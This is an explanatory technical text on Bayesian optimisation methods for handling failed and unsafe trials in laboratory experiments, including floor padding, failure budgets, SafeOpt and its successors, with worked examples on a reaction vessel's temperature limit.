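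Suppose candidate A has an expected improvement of 5 percentage points and a 0.4 probability of success, while B has an expected improvement of 3 points and a 0.9 probability of success. Multiplying the two gives 2.0 for A and 2.7 for B, so the agent runs B.

In a second approach, the agent discards every candidate whose probability of success is below a threshold t, then picks the remaining candidate with the highest expected improvement. With a threshold of 0.2, both candidates remain and the agent picks A, but a threshold of 0.5 excludes A. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend the product when failure is undesirable but not critical, and a threshold when failed experiments are expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from.

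Hickman and colleagues add a score that becomes more cautious as failures accumulate:

(1 − cᵗ) × α(x) + cᵗ × P(feasible at x)

Here α is the ordinary acquisition score, c is the fraction of trials that have failed so far, and t is a number the user chooses (not the threshold above). Once any trial has succeeded, c is less than 1, so a larger t gives feasibility less weight. The paper describes the opposite effect in its text, but it uses t = 1000 to switch the classifier off, which is consistent with the formula.

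This score adds a yield to a probability, so it depends on the units of yield. Hickman and colleagues therefore standardise the results first. If yields have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected improvements of A and B become 0.5 and 0.3. With t = 1, the agent picks A until about 29% of its trials have failed, then switches to B. With t = 2, it switches at about 53%.

| Rule (illustrative) | A | B | Next trial |
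|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement alone | 5 | 3 | A |
| Product | 2.0 | 2.7 | B |
| Threshold of 0.2 | 5 | 3 | A |
| Threshold of 0.5 | Excluded | 3 | B |
| Interpolated, t = 1, 40% of trials failed | 0.46 | 0.54 | B |
| Product, with probability capped at 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |

The last row shows a variant that Hickman and colleagues use in their tests. It treats all settings with at least a 50% chance of success as equally feasible, which they found stops the search from getting trapped in regions already known to be feasible. Capping feasibility in this way reverses the choice between A and B.

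None of these scores includes the time it takes to clean up after a failed run. Suppose a successful run takes one hour, but a failed one takes five because someone has to scrape out the vessel. A then takes 3.4 hours on average and B takes 1.4. Dividing the products by these times gives 0.6 points per hour for A and 1.9 for B, so B now scores more than three times as high as A, rather than about a third higher.

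### Replacing a failure with the worst result

An optimiser can also use just one model if it gives each failed trial a made-up result. Wakabayashi and colleagues use the worst value from any successful trial so far, and call this floor padding. The padded value lowers the model's predictions around the failure, which steers the search elsewhere. The user doesn't have to choose a penalty, because it is taken from earlier results.

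They first compared the options on two invented functions with regions where every trial failed, running each method five times for 100 trials. A fixed penalty worked well only if it suited the function. A value of 0 gave faster early progress on one function, and −1 worked better on the other. Floor padding made fast early progress on both, although the best fixed penalty had overtaken it on one of them by the end. Adding a classifier to floor padding slowed the search on one function and made little difference on the other. Five runs are too few to settle small differences, but floor padding met the team's need for a method that would work quickly without tuning.

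They then used it to grow films of SrRuO₃, a metallic oxide used for electrodes. In molecular beam epitaxy, beams of atoms build up a crystal layer by layer in a vacuum chamber. The optimiser chose the supply of ruthenium, the growth temperature (700 to 900 °C) and the distance between the ozone nozzle and the film. These settings had 400,000 possible combinations, and a typical machine can do only a few runs a day. The goal was to maximise the film's resistivity at 300 K divided by its resistivity at 4 K, a ratio that is higher for purer crystals. A run counted as a failure if electron diffraction showed impurities or no clear sign of SrRuO₃.

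One of the five random starting runs failed, so it was assigned a value of 13.1, the worst seen by then. The best of the five had reached 33.4. Within 35 runs the optimiser found a film with a ratio of 80.1, the highest reported for SrRuO₃ films under this kind of strain. The failed run differed from the best recipe by only 6 °C and 3 mm, but its ruthenium supply was much higher. Narrowing the search because of that failure could easily have ruled out the right temperature and distance. The campaign is good evidence that the method works on real equipment, but the team didn't repeat it with a different way of handling failures, so how much floor padding contributed is unknown.

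Floor padding can make an optimiser overlook good settings near the edge of the feasible region. Suppose the vessel produces the wrong crystal at 2.5 mL/min, but would give an excellent yield of the right one at 2.25. The successful trials so far, all at 1 mL/min or below, have yields between 50% and 70%. The yield model has a prior mean of 65%, a standard deviation of 10 points and a length scale of 0.5 mL/min. Floor padding gives the failure the lowest observed yield, 50%. This pulls the prediction at 2.25 mL/min down to about 52%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and leaves almost no expected improvement there. If the failure were used only in a separate feasibility model, the expected improvement would be about 2 points, and the setting would be worth considering even after multiplying by a 50% chance of success.

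The made-up result is also misleading when the failure had nothing to do with the recipe. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that a result may be missing because of a fault in the measurement, analysis or equipment. If a robot drops a sample made with a good recipe, floor padding will steer the search away from that recipe. After such a fault, the laboratory should repeat the measurement or the run.

### How the methods compare in simulation

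In a much larger comparison, *Anubis*, Hickman and colleagues tested eleven strategies, including random search, on mathematical functions with hidden forbidden regions. Each strategy had 100 trials per campaign, and they repeated every campaign 100 times. At each step they measured the regret, the gap between the best result found so far and the best possible one, and added it up over the campaign. They then ranked the strategies from 1 (lowest total regret) to 11. The table gives the average rank, followed by the percentage of failed trials, for some of the strategies on the four functions with continuous settings.

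| Strategy | Branin | Dejong | Styblinski–Tang | Hyper-ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 9.2; 27.7% | 8.2; 45.2% | 8.8; 55.7% | 8.5; 45.4% |
| Ignore feasibility | 9.1; 83.1% | 9.7; 93.3% | 9.2; 94.0% | 6.6; 63.3% |
| Floor padding | 6.1; 3.2% | 6.9; 8.3% | 5.9; 6.6% | 7.5; 8.7% |
| Product (capped) | 4.6; 11.0% | 4.3; 49.7% | 4.4; 15.4% | 4.2; 6.2% |
| Threshold of 0.2 | 6.4; 24.5% | 6.7; 83.6% | 6.6; 50.0% | 4.9; 8.9% |
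| Threshold of 0.5 | 4.3; 9.4% | 4.1; 49.6% | 4.4; 13.8% | 5.0; 8.6% |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 3.5; 7.9% | 4.9; 16.0% | 4.3; 9.9% | 5.0; 7.3% |
| Interpolated, t = 1 (capped) | 4.8; 13.7% | 4.1; 50.7% | 4.1; 15.0% | 4.5; 6.2% |

Ignoring feasibility went badly because the optimiser kept proposing the same failed settings. Floor padding produced the fewest failures on three of the four functions, but usually ranked behind the strategies that used a classifier moderately. Hickman and colleagues attribute this to failed trials making good regions nearby look worse. Their result conflicts with the earlier finding that a classifier slows the search. They used a different acquisition function and capped some of the probabilities, so the disagreement may come from the details of the classifier methods. Their evidence on these test functions is stronger because they ran 100 repeats instead of five,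 but the ranks don't show how large the differences in regret were.

If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would allow at most 80%, 50% and 20% of trials to fail, on average. The failure rates in the Dejong column were close to these limits, at 84%, 50% and 16%. Someone who sets a threshold of 0.8 should therefore be prepared for about one trial in five to fail, even though the rate was lower on the other functions.

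A more realistic test used 1,276 possible hybrid perovskites, materials for solar cells. An earlier computational screening had found only 111 of them stable, and seven of those also had suitable electronic properties. The search had to find one of the seven, and an unstable material counted as a failure. Random search tried 13.6% of the candidates before succeeding. The optimiser tried 8.9% when it ignored feasibility and 4.1% with a threshold of 0.5. Floor padding performed about as well as the threshold, at 4.2%.

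Hickman and colleagues estimate that the threshold avoided about 180 failed experiments compared with ignoring feasibility. That number seems too high, because it equals their 14% reduction in the failure rate multiplied by all 1,276 candidates, and neither search tried nearly that many. By their averages, the threshold search tried about 52 materials, of which 39 failed, and the search that ignored feasibility tried about 114, of which 99 failed. The threshold therefore avoided closer to 60 failures, which is still substantial.

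Ignoring feasibility worked well in the other chemical test, a search for the most potent of 270 possible inhibitors of a cancer-related enzyme. A molecule counted as a failure if chemists could not make it, which was true of only about 21% of the candidates. The optimiser found the best molecule after trying 7.6% of the candidates when it ignored feasibility, 8.0% with the product score and 16.2% with a threshold of 0.8. The software never proposed the same molecule twice, so the optimiser could not keep retrying one that had failed.

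The cautious threshold had a lower failure rate in this test, 19.9% compared with 32.8% when the optimiser ignored feasibility. But its search took twice as long, so it probably had more failures in total, about nine compared with seven. When the task was to find all 13 of the best trade-offs among three target proteins, the threshold search had fewer total failures. It failed 24 times in about 209 molecules, compared with 42 times in 137 for the search that ignored feasibility. A laboratory that pays for each failure should therefore compare total failures as well as failure rates.

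All of these were computed benchmarks, not live campaigns. In the inhibitor test, chemists had tried to make only 96 of the molecules, and a model predicted whether they could have made the other 174. Measurements had no noise, equipment didn't drift, and a failure never affected the next trial. The results are a reasonable guide to which scores make the search efficient, but they give little indication of how many failures a real laboratory would have.

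Hickman and colleagues recommend first estimating how much of the range will fail, then choosing a strategy based on how serious a failure would be. If failures hardly matter, the fastest search is best. For moderately serious failures, they suggest a threshold of 0.5 or the interpolated score with t = 1, and for serious ones a threshold near 0.8.

### Spending a limited number of failures

The scores described so far don't limit the number of failures, so they don't suit the laboratory that has six sensor tips and can burn out only five.

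*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that tracks how many trials and allowed failures remain. One example is tuning an industrial drill, where a few bad settings may break drill bits but the other trials can reveal how to drill faster. The algorithm doesn't need a known safe setting to start from. It explores the safe areas it has found, and risks a failure elsewhere when it expects no further improvement in those areas.

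A simple rule shows how the failure budget affects the next choice. The agent divides the failures it has left by the trials it has left, and tries only candidates whose chance of failure is no higher than the result. With five failures allowed in 20 trials, the limit starts at 25%, so the agent can try candidate B, which has a 10% chance of failure, but not A, which has a 60% chance. If only one of the first 14 trials fails, the agent has four failures left for six trials, so the limit rises to 67% and it can try A. If four of the first ten trials fail, the limit falls to 10%, which only just allows B. Unused failures have no value once the campaign ends, so it makes sense to take more risk late in a campaign that has gone well.

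Since a simple count treats mild and severe failures alike, Xu and colleagues give the agent a budget for the total severity of its violations. They tested this on a simulated vapour-compression system of the type that cools buildings. The optimiser's task was to reduce power consumption by adjusting a valve and two fans, while keeping the refrigerant leaving the compressor below 331 K. A small, brief excess does little harm, but a large one can damage the machine. They therefore scored the severity of each trial as the square of the excess in kelvin, so 1 K above the limit counts as 1 and 10 K counts as 100.

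Before each trial, the algorithm subtracts the costs so far from the budget. It then picks the setting with the highest product score among those that meet the condition

P(cost of this trial ≤ β × remaining budget) ≥ 1 − ε

where β is the share of the remaining budget that one trial may use, and ε is the tolerated chance of exceeding that share. Because the cost is the square of the excess, the largest affordable excess is √(β × remaining budget).

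Suppose the budget is 10, β is 1, ε is 1%, and the temperature predictions have a standard deviation of 1 K (the last two figures are illustrative). The first trial may exceed the limit by up to 3.2 K. To allow for prediction error, the agent may only choose settings with a predicted temperature of up to 331.8 K, slightly above the limit. If the trial exceeds the limit by 2 K, it uses 4 of the budget and leaves 6. The highest allowed prediction then falls to 331.1 K. After another excess of 2 K, it falls to 330.1 K, and the agent has to choose settings with a predicted temperature below the limit.

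In the simulation, the method with a violation budget of 10 cut power consumption by about 9% from the best starting setting within 20 steps and stayed within the budget. Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation improved slightly more slowly, and its violations were more than ten times that budget. It made large changes to the valve while keeping the indoor fan slow, and its score didn't penalise the high temperatures that resulted. This is persuasive evidence that the severity of failures matters, although it comes from a single simulated machine.

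Xu and colleagues also prove that the probability of the campaign staying within its budget is at least the product of all the (1 − ε) terms. For a 95% probability over 20 trials, each ε can be about 0.26%. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process gives the right probabilities. If it doesn't, the campaign can exceed its budget, and the algorithm stops only after that happens.

### When these methods are wrong for the hazard

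A laboratory should use these methods for a limit only if it could accept the worst failure in the search range on the next trial. It could accept getting the wrong crystal, but not overheating the vessel.

A classifier that predicts failures may be unsuitable if nobody would be willing to run a single failing trial on purpose, because it can't reliably locate the boundary between success and failure until it has been trained on a failure. Its errors are also likely to be largest in unfamiliar regions, where the acquisition score tends to send the agent.

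Another sign is that the laboratory needs a very low failure rate. Hickman and colleagues recommend a threshold near 0.8 for the most inconvenient failures, which in their examples include preparing dangerous substances. That advice is hard to defend for anything that could injure someone. The earlier target of a 1% risk over 50 trials would require a threshold of about 0.9998. A blurred classifier like the one Wakabayashi and colleagues used may not reach that figure anywhere, even at settings that have already worked, so the agent would have no settings it was allowed to try.

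A single failure label can also cover events with different consequences. "No product collected" might mean that the wrong crystal formed, or that crystals blocked the outlet while pressure built up behind them. A classifier trained on that label would treat the two as equally bad. Researchers should label them separately before the campaign and not count the blockage as an acceptable failure.

Failures that change the equipment are a problem too. A bad batch may leave a crust on the vessel wall, which slows cooling in the next run. A failure that the optimiser records as the loss of a single batch may then cause a later trial to exceed a safety limit.

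Most real campaigns have both kinds of constraint. The agent can use the product score to look for the right crystal, but only among settings that a stricter method has already certified as keeping the temperature safe.

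## Optimising when no trial may breach a limit

The stricter method is safe Bayesian optimisation. Most versions are based on SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) presented in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One motivating case was a therapy that stimulates an injured spinal cord through implanted electrodes. Clinicians want the stimulation pattern that produces the strongest muscle response, but some patterns are painful or harmful, so they start from a pattern they know is tolerable and try similar ones. SafeOpt also starts from settings known to be safe, but it calculates how far from them the next trial may go.

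### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

The original algorithm tries to maximise a single quantity, f(x), which must never fall below a threshold h. It needs a finite list of possible settings x, a Gaussian process that predicts f, and a Lipschitz constant L such that the values of f at two settings a distance d apart differ by at most L × d.

People supply the starting safe set, which contains at least one setting where they already know that f(x) ≥ h. SafeOpt then repeats five steps:

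1. Compute the bounds. For every setting, the Gaussian process gives an interval μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where β controls the width. SafeOpt keeps only the part that overlaps with all the earlier intervals for that setting, so the bounds can tighten but never loosen. Call the two ends low(x) and high(x).
2. Enlarge the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some x already in the set satisfies low(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h. Even if f is as bad as the bounds allow at x, and then falls as steeply as L allows, it is still acceptable at x′.
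3. Find the possible optima. These are the safe settings whose high(x) is at least as large as the best low(x) in the safe set. Every other safe setting is worse than one the algorithm already has.
4. Find the expanders. These are the safe settings where a good result could certify something new, which means that high(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the safe set.
5. Among the possible optima and the expanders, run the setting with the widest interval, and update the Gaussian process with the result.

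The fourth step leads to trials at settings that are clearly not the best, but skipping these trials can keep the search from reaching better settings. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always runs the safe setting with the highest upper confidence bound. On 100 random functions, each with 100 different starting points, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped poor settings at the edge of the safe set, where trials would have expanded the set to include better ones.

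### Approaching 80 °C

The vessel has a maximum temperature instead of a minimum yield. This requires one model for the yield and another for the temperature, and the safety test uses an upper bound instead of a lower one. A new feed rate joins the safe set if the upper bound on the temperature at some certified rate, plus L times the distance between the two rates, is at most 80 °C.

Suppose the laboratory adds 2 °C to each measured peak to allow for measurement error, and assumes that the peak rises by at most 25 °C for each extra mL/min. (The invented equation gives a true slope of 20, which the laboratory doesn't know.) A full-length run at 2 mL/min peaks at 60 °C, so the upper bound on its peak is 62 °C. That leaves 18 °C below the limit, and 18/25 = 0.72, so the laboratory can certify feed rates up to 2.72 mL/min.

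If the laboratory has also run 1 mL/min, the bounds might look like this:

| Feed rate (illustrative) | Temperature bounds | Yield bounds | Possible optimum? | Expander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mL/min | 38–42 °C | 58–62% | No | No |
| 2 mL/min | 58–62 °C | 64–68% | Yes | Yes |
| 2.7 mL/min | 65–79 °C | 60–76% | Yes | Yes |

The yield at 1 mL/min is at most 62%, and 2 mL/min is sure to give at least 64%, so 1 mL/min can't be the best flow rate. Another run there couldn't enlarge the safe set either. Even if the true temperature at 1 mL/min were 38 °C, the assumed slope would only guarantee safety up to 2.68 mL/min, which is already in the set. The intervals for both yield and temperature are widest at 2.7 mL/min, so the agent runs that next.

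From there the agent moves towards the limit in ever smaller steps:

| Trial (illustrative) | Feed rate | Measured peak | Upper bound | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 mL/min | 60.0 °C | 62.0 °C | 2.72 mL/min |
| 2 | 2.70 mL/min | 74.0 °C | 76.0 °C | 2.86 mL/min |
| 3 | 2.86 mL/min | 77.2 °C | 79.2 °C | 2.892 mL/min |
| 4 | 2.89 mL/min | 77.8 °C | 79.8 °C | 2.898 mL/min |

If the pump can move only in steps of 0.01 mL/min, the fourth trial certifies no new feed rate and the expansion ends at 2.89 mL/min. A perfectly adjustable pump would keep getting closer to 2.9 mL/min without passing it. At 2.9 mL/min the contents peak at 78 °C and the upper bound is exactly 80 °C, which leaves no room for another step. The true limit is 3 mL/min, so the laboratory gives up about 3% of the feed rate by being cautious.

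The 2 °C margin determines where the expansion of the safe set ends. If the laboratory halved it, for example by averaging four runs with independent errors, the safe set could grow to about 2.95 mL/min. The Lipschitz constant mainly determines how many runs the expansion takes. At 25 °C per mL/min, each run at the edge of the safe set covers 80% of the remaining distance to 2.9, and three runs bring the certified edge within 0.01 of it. With a more cautious constant of 50, each run covers only 40%, and the agent needs nine runs to get that close. A coarse pump can also stop the expansion early. If the pump could change the flow only in steps of 0.1 mL/min, the agent would stop at 2.8, because a run there certifies flow rates only up to 2.88.

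### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt is safe and that it finds a good setting, but only under several assumptions. Every setting in the starting safe set must really be safe, and L must really be an upper bound on the slope. The measurement noise must average zero, whatever happened in earlier trials, and stay within a fixed bound. The function f must also suit the chosen kernel. The proof expresses this as a bound B on the squared norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which roughly means that f may not be much more jagged than the kernel implies. The interval width then has to follow the formula

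β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

where t is the number of the trial, δ is the tolerated probability of failure, and γ_t is the most information that t measurements could give about f.

If all this holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the campaign satisfies f(x) ≥ h, and after a finite number of trials the recommended setting, which is the one with the highest low(x), is within ε of the best reachable one. The user chooses the accuracy ε. The probability covers the whole campaign, so a laboratory that tolerates a 1% risk can set δ to 0.01 without dividing it among the trials.

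"Reachable" has an exact meaning. If an algorithm can learn f only to within ε, then from a set S of safe settings it can certify, at most,

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in S}

The reachable set is the result of applying this rule to the starting safe set repeatedly until it adds nothing new. For the vessel, with ε = 2 °C and the sign reversed, it includes every feed rate below 2.9 mL/min. If the yield were much higher at 2.95 mL/min, SafeOpt would never detect this, and the theorem would still hold. Halving ε for greater accuracy at least quadruples the number of trials after which the proof guarantees a good recommendation.

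The formula for β is also far too cautious to use. For the fiftieth trial, with δ = 0.01 and γ_t as low as 1, √β is about 430. If the model's standard deviation were only 0.1 °C, the agent would have to stay 43 °C below the limit. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, derive a tighter formula but warn that it too may be impractical. In their experiments they set √β to 2, and point out that a constant value roughly limits the risk of each trial instead of the risk of the whole campaign. With normally distributed errors, a setting at the edge of what this rule permits has a 2.3% chance of a breach. Thirty independent trials at the edge would have about a 50% chance of at least one breach. Many trials lie further inside the limit, so the actual risk is usually lower, but a campaign run this way doesn't have the theorem's 1 − δ guarantee.

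The first tests of SafeOpt used existing data, so they put nobody at risk. For the spinal therapy, Sui and colleagues had the algorithm choose among recordings of 351 stimulations in injured rats. They also tested it on film ratings, where the aim was to avoid recommending any film that the viewer would rate below average. In both tests, SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set and very rarely chose something unsafe, while an ordinary optimiser did so quite quickly. Tests on recorded data can show whether the selection rule works, but not how equipment might behave differently in a live experiment.

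### Separate limits for separate hazards

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested safe optimisation on a small, real four-rotor drone. The drone had to move one metre to the side, and the algorithm adjusted two numbers in its controller. In the first experiment, the only constraint was that performance must not fall significantly below the starting controller's. The search range deliberately included settings certain to cause a crash. Performance stayed above the threshold in all 30 evaluations, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly, whereas the starting controller had performed poorly.

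The same approach failed with a different controller. The performance measure covered only the drone's distance from its target position, so very aggressive settings scored well. These settings amplified the measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. Good performance had been a reasonable sign of safety for the first controller but not for the second. A chemist who treated a high yield as a sign of a safe run would make the same mistake, since the yield could keep improving up to the safety limit and beyond it.

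SafeOpt-MC gives each safety constraint its own measurement and model. It adds a setting to the safe set only if the setting passes for every constraint. For the drone, the researchers added a rotation speed limit of 0.5 radians per second. The algorithm then stopped expanding the safe set before it broke this limit, and found a better controller in a different part of the range of settings, where stronger damping kept the rotation down.

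They also removed the Lipschitz constant, as *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) had done for the drone. The algorithm certifies a setting if the Gaussian process's own bound for it lies within the limit. The safety proof still holds without the constant, but it is harder to prove that the algorithm explores everything reachable.

The kernel's length scale now determines how far the agent can move from a tested setting, as L did before. Suppose the temperature model for the vessel has a prior mean of 60 °C, a prior standard deviation of 20 °C and a length scale of 1 mL/min. After a noise-free run at 2 mL/min that peaks at 60 °C, the upper bound, set two standard deviations above the mean, stays below 80 °C up to about 2.5 mL/min. With a length scale of 2 mL/min, it stays below 80 °C up to about 3.1 mL/min, which is past the true limit. Berkenkamp and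 colleagues therefore fix the length scale before the campaign, because refitting it as data arrive can produce intervals that no longer contain the true function.

SafeOpt-MC can also account for conditions the agent can't choose, called contexts. In one experiment, a drone flew in a circle, and the context was its speed. The researchers started with data from flights at 1 metre per second and raised the speed only as far as they could use the model to certify at least one controller as safe. They reached 1.8 metres per second without breaching the limits. The best controller at that speed was gentler than the best one at 1 metre per second.

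For the vessel, the cooling water's temperature is a natural context. If the water is 30 °C instead of 20 °C, the contents peak 10 °C higher at every feed rate. An agent that knows this can raise the upper bound for 2 mL/min from 62 to 72 °C and certify feed rates up to 2.32 mL/min before running any trials with the warmer water. The guarantee requires at least one certified setting in every context the agent meets. If a context has none, the agent should stop and ask someone.

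### Spending fewer trials near the limit

SafeOpt switches between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best setting inside it, so the quality of its trials can go up and down throughout a campaign. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2018, enlarges the safe set first, then uses the remaining trials for optimisation. This makes the later trials more productive, but someone has to decide when to switch, and the first stage may explore useless regions. If the vessel's yield were highest at 1.5 mL/min, the campaign's most dangerous trials, at 2.86 and 2.89 mL/min, would have been wasted.

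GoOSE, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), expands the safe set only where this helps the goal. An ordinary optimiser proposes the next setting. If that setting isn't yet certified safe, GoOSE runs safe trials that could certify it, and drops the setting if they can't. For the vessel, if the optimiser never proposed feed rates above 2 mL/min, GoOSE would never run a trial near 80 °C. This seems the better default for a laboratory, because exploring close to a limit has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong.

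An agent can also save trials by choosing the safe setting whose result would reveal most about whether other settings are safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) uses this criterion instead of picking the widest interval. A trial at 2.7 mL/min scores well if its result would do much to settle whether 2.9 mL/min is acceptable, while a trial with an equally uncertain result scores poorly if it would reveal nothing about neighbouring settings.

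The criterion uses only the Gaussian process, so it needs no Lipschitz constant, and it works directly on a continuous range instead of a list of settings. Bottero and colleagues combine it with a standard acquisition function for the optimisation. They prove that the method can learn the reachable optimum as accurately as the user wants while keeping every trial safe with high probability. The method is still limited to the best optimum it can reach from the start.

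### Many settings at once

With one pump, the agent can check the bounds at every feed rate. But six settings with 20 possible values each have 64 million combinations, which is too many to check after every trial. The models also need more data, because a Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel learns little about settings far from those the agent has tried.

Kirschner and colleagues introduced LineBO in 2019. It draws a line through the range of settings, runs SafeOpt along that line as if there were only one setting to adjust, and then repeats the process with another line. The researchers used it to increase the beam intensity of SwissFEL, an X-ray laser in Switzerland, by adjusting up to 40 settings under safety constraints.

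Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, object that LineBO often needs hundreds of trials, and sometimes more than a thousand. That many trials is acceptable when each is quick and does no damage. If each took an hour, as a chemical reaction might, a thousand would occupy a reaction vessel for six weeks.

Their own method, SafeCtrlBO, treats the result as a sum of contributions from single settings and small groups of settings. If one setting has much the same effect whatever the others are, a trial that changes it gives information about many combinations. To simplify the search for expanders, SafeCtrlBO considers only settings on the boundary of the safe set during its first stage, and runs the most uncertain of them. In the vessel, this means always running the highest certified feed rate. Doing so expands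 the safe set efficiently but leaves no spare margin in those trials, so the bounds have to be right.

Wang and colleagues tested SafeCtrlBO on a physical electric motor. Such a motor has three controllers with two settings each, and an engineer may need several minutes to evaluate one combination. They report that SafeCtrlBO found the best settings more efficiently than earlier safe methods while keeping the motor within its limits. A chemical reaction could realistically have six settings too, but it is an open question whether yields and temperatures split into separate contributions as neatly. For example, a catalyst's effect often depends strongly on the temperature.

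### Safe settings beyond a dangerous range

All the methods described so far expand from the starting safe set, so they can't cross a dangerous range to reach safe settings on the other side. *BOATS* (Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with one variable. The constraint holds between 0.5 and 9 and again between 12.5 and 15, and the best setting is 14. When SafeOpt started in the lower range, it found the best setting there but never reached 14. It would have found 14 if the starting safe set had included a setting near it. A chemist who knows of two quite different safe recipes should therefore give the agent both.

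When nobody knows a safe setting on the other side of an unsafe region, the agent can still look for one if it can abandon a trial partway through. *GoSafe* (2021), an extension of SafeOpt, and its successor *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) both use this idea. According to the 2023 paper, GoSafe becomes impractical when the state of the equipment takes more than about three numbers to describe. GoSafeOpt removes this restriction.

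GoSafeOpt begins like SafeOpt, but it also records every state the equipment passes through during a safe trial. If a run at 2 mL/min passes through 50 °C and stays safe to the end, 2 mL/min is a safe backup whenever the vessel is at 50 °C, however it got there. Once the algorithm has finished expanding the safe set as SafeOpt does, it tries settings outside that set and monitors each trial as it runs. It switches to a backup if it can no longer guarantee that any backup will still work at the next check.

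Suppose the agent tries 4 mL/min, which would eventually heat the vessel to 100 °C. It checks the temperature every ten seconds, and the contents can warm by at most 1.3 °C between checks. The earlier run at 2 mL/min reached 60 °C, with an upper bound of 62 °C, which is 18 °C below the limit. If starting 1 °C hotter raises the later peak by no more than 1 °C, then 2 mL/min is a safe backup up to 60 + 18 − 1.3 = 76.7 °C (ignoring error in the readings during the run). The trial at 4 mL/min reaches that temperature after about 12 minutes. The agent then slows the pump to 2 mL/min, the contents cool without having breached the limit, and the agent records 4 mL/min as a failure. A trial at 2.8 mL/min would settle at 76 °C, so it would run to the end and the setting would join the safe set.

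Sukhija and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every trial in the campaign stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, including the abandoned ones. They ran a 200-trial campaign 20 times on a simulated robot arm with two separate safe regions. SafeOpt stayed in its starting region and hardly improved on the first controller. GoSafeOpt crossed to the other region and came very close to the best result from an exhaustive search. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, which is about four breaches in 4,000 trials. The breaches occurred during ordinary expansion, not during the jumps.

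In a second simulated task, the researchers also tried constrained Bayesian optimisation. It performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but made more than 15 unsafe trials on average, while GoSafeOpt made none. They then used GoSafeOpt on a physical arm and report that it outperformed competing safe methods there too.

GoSafeOpt is harder to apply to chemistry than to robotics, because a backup has to work from the equipment's actual state, and a thermometer doesn't measure how much unreacted reagent has built up. Slowing the pump may be enough with 3 mL of unreacted reagent but not with 15 mL, so the recorded state would have to include an estimate of that amount. GoSafeOpt also assumes that a constraint depends on the worst moment of a run, such as the highest temperature. It doesn't cover limits on a cumulative total, such as the amount of toxic gas released during the run, because switching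 to a backup can't undo what has already built up.

### From machines to chemistry

The physical tests described here used a drone, a robot arm, a motor, an accelerator and, in the work of Dharmaputra and colleagues, two laboratory combustors. Dharmaputra and colleagues also cite a test in which Khosravi and colleagues tuned a grinding machine with SafeOpt and achieved 20% better performance than with the nominal tuning. None of these tests used safe optimisation to choose reaction conditions for making a chemical product.

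The combustors are the closest to chemistry. In a gas turbine, the flame and the sound waves around it can strengthen each other until the pressure swings damage the machine. In the first combustor, which burned hydrogen and methane, a microphone picked up the sound and a loudspeaker played it back to cancel the oscillation. The algorithm adjusted the loudspeaker's gain and time delay. The second combustor had two flames with a combined power of 73.4 kW and used very short electrical discharges instead of a loudspeaker. An analyser measured its emissions of nitric oxide, a pollutant that a constraint might limit.

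Dharmaputra and colleagues report that the approach worked on both combustors. On the first, they also tried two variants of SafeOpt. One switches to pure optimisation after a set number of trials, much like StageOpt. The other adds an upper limit on the pressure swings after the early trials, because SafeOpt might otherwise keep the combustor running under strong oscillations to enlarge the safe set. In all these tests, the algorithm controlled only the response to a flame whose fuel and air supply other people had set. The work is therefore good evidence that safe optimisation can run on hot, noisy equipment, but only indirect evidence that it could choose safe operating conditions.

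Finding the starting safe set is also difficult. Dharmaputra and colleagues found theirs through preliminary runs at several settings that no calculation had certified as safe. That may be acceptable on a well-monitored combustor, but for a reaction that might run away, the starting setting has to come from calorimetry or from runs on a much smaller scale.

Chemical trials are also slow. The drone's 30 evaluations took two and a half minutes of flight in total, at five seconds each. A run in the vessel at 2 mL/min takes about 37 minutes to come within 1 °C of its final temperature, so 30 full-length runs would take most of a day, not counting the time to clean the vessel between them.

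## Why safety guarantees fail on real equipment

SafeOpt's proof holds only if its assumptions about the starting settings, noise, slope and kernel are correct, and if the equipment behaves the same way throughout the trials. Each of these conditions can fail in a reactor, and the software will often keep certifying settings as safe when they do.

### The confidence multiplier

The algorithm works out its safe set from the interval that the Gaussian process gives for each setting, μ(x) ± βσ(x). (Recent papers put β itself here, so it corresponds to √β in the earlier formula.) For the proof to hold, the intervals must contain the true function at every setting and after every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a multiplier that software can compute during the campaign:

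β_t = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

R is an upper bound on the spread of the noise, and λ is the noise variance entered in the model (1 or less in this version). K_t is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of trials so far, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. B is an upper bound on the norm of the function.

The norm measures how large and jagged a function is by the standards of the kernel. If we build the function from kernel-shaped bumps, f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i), its squared norm is

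‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j)

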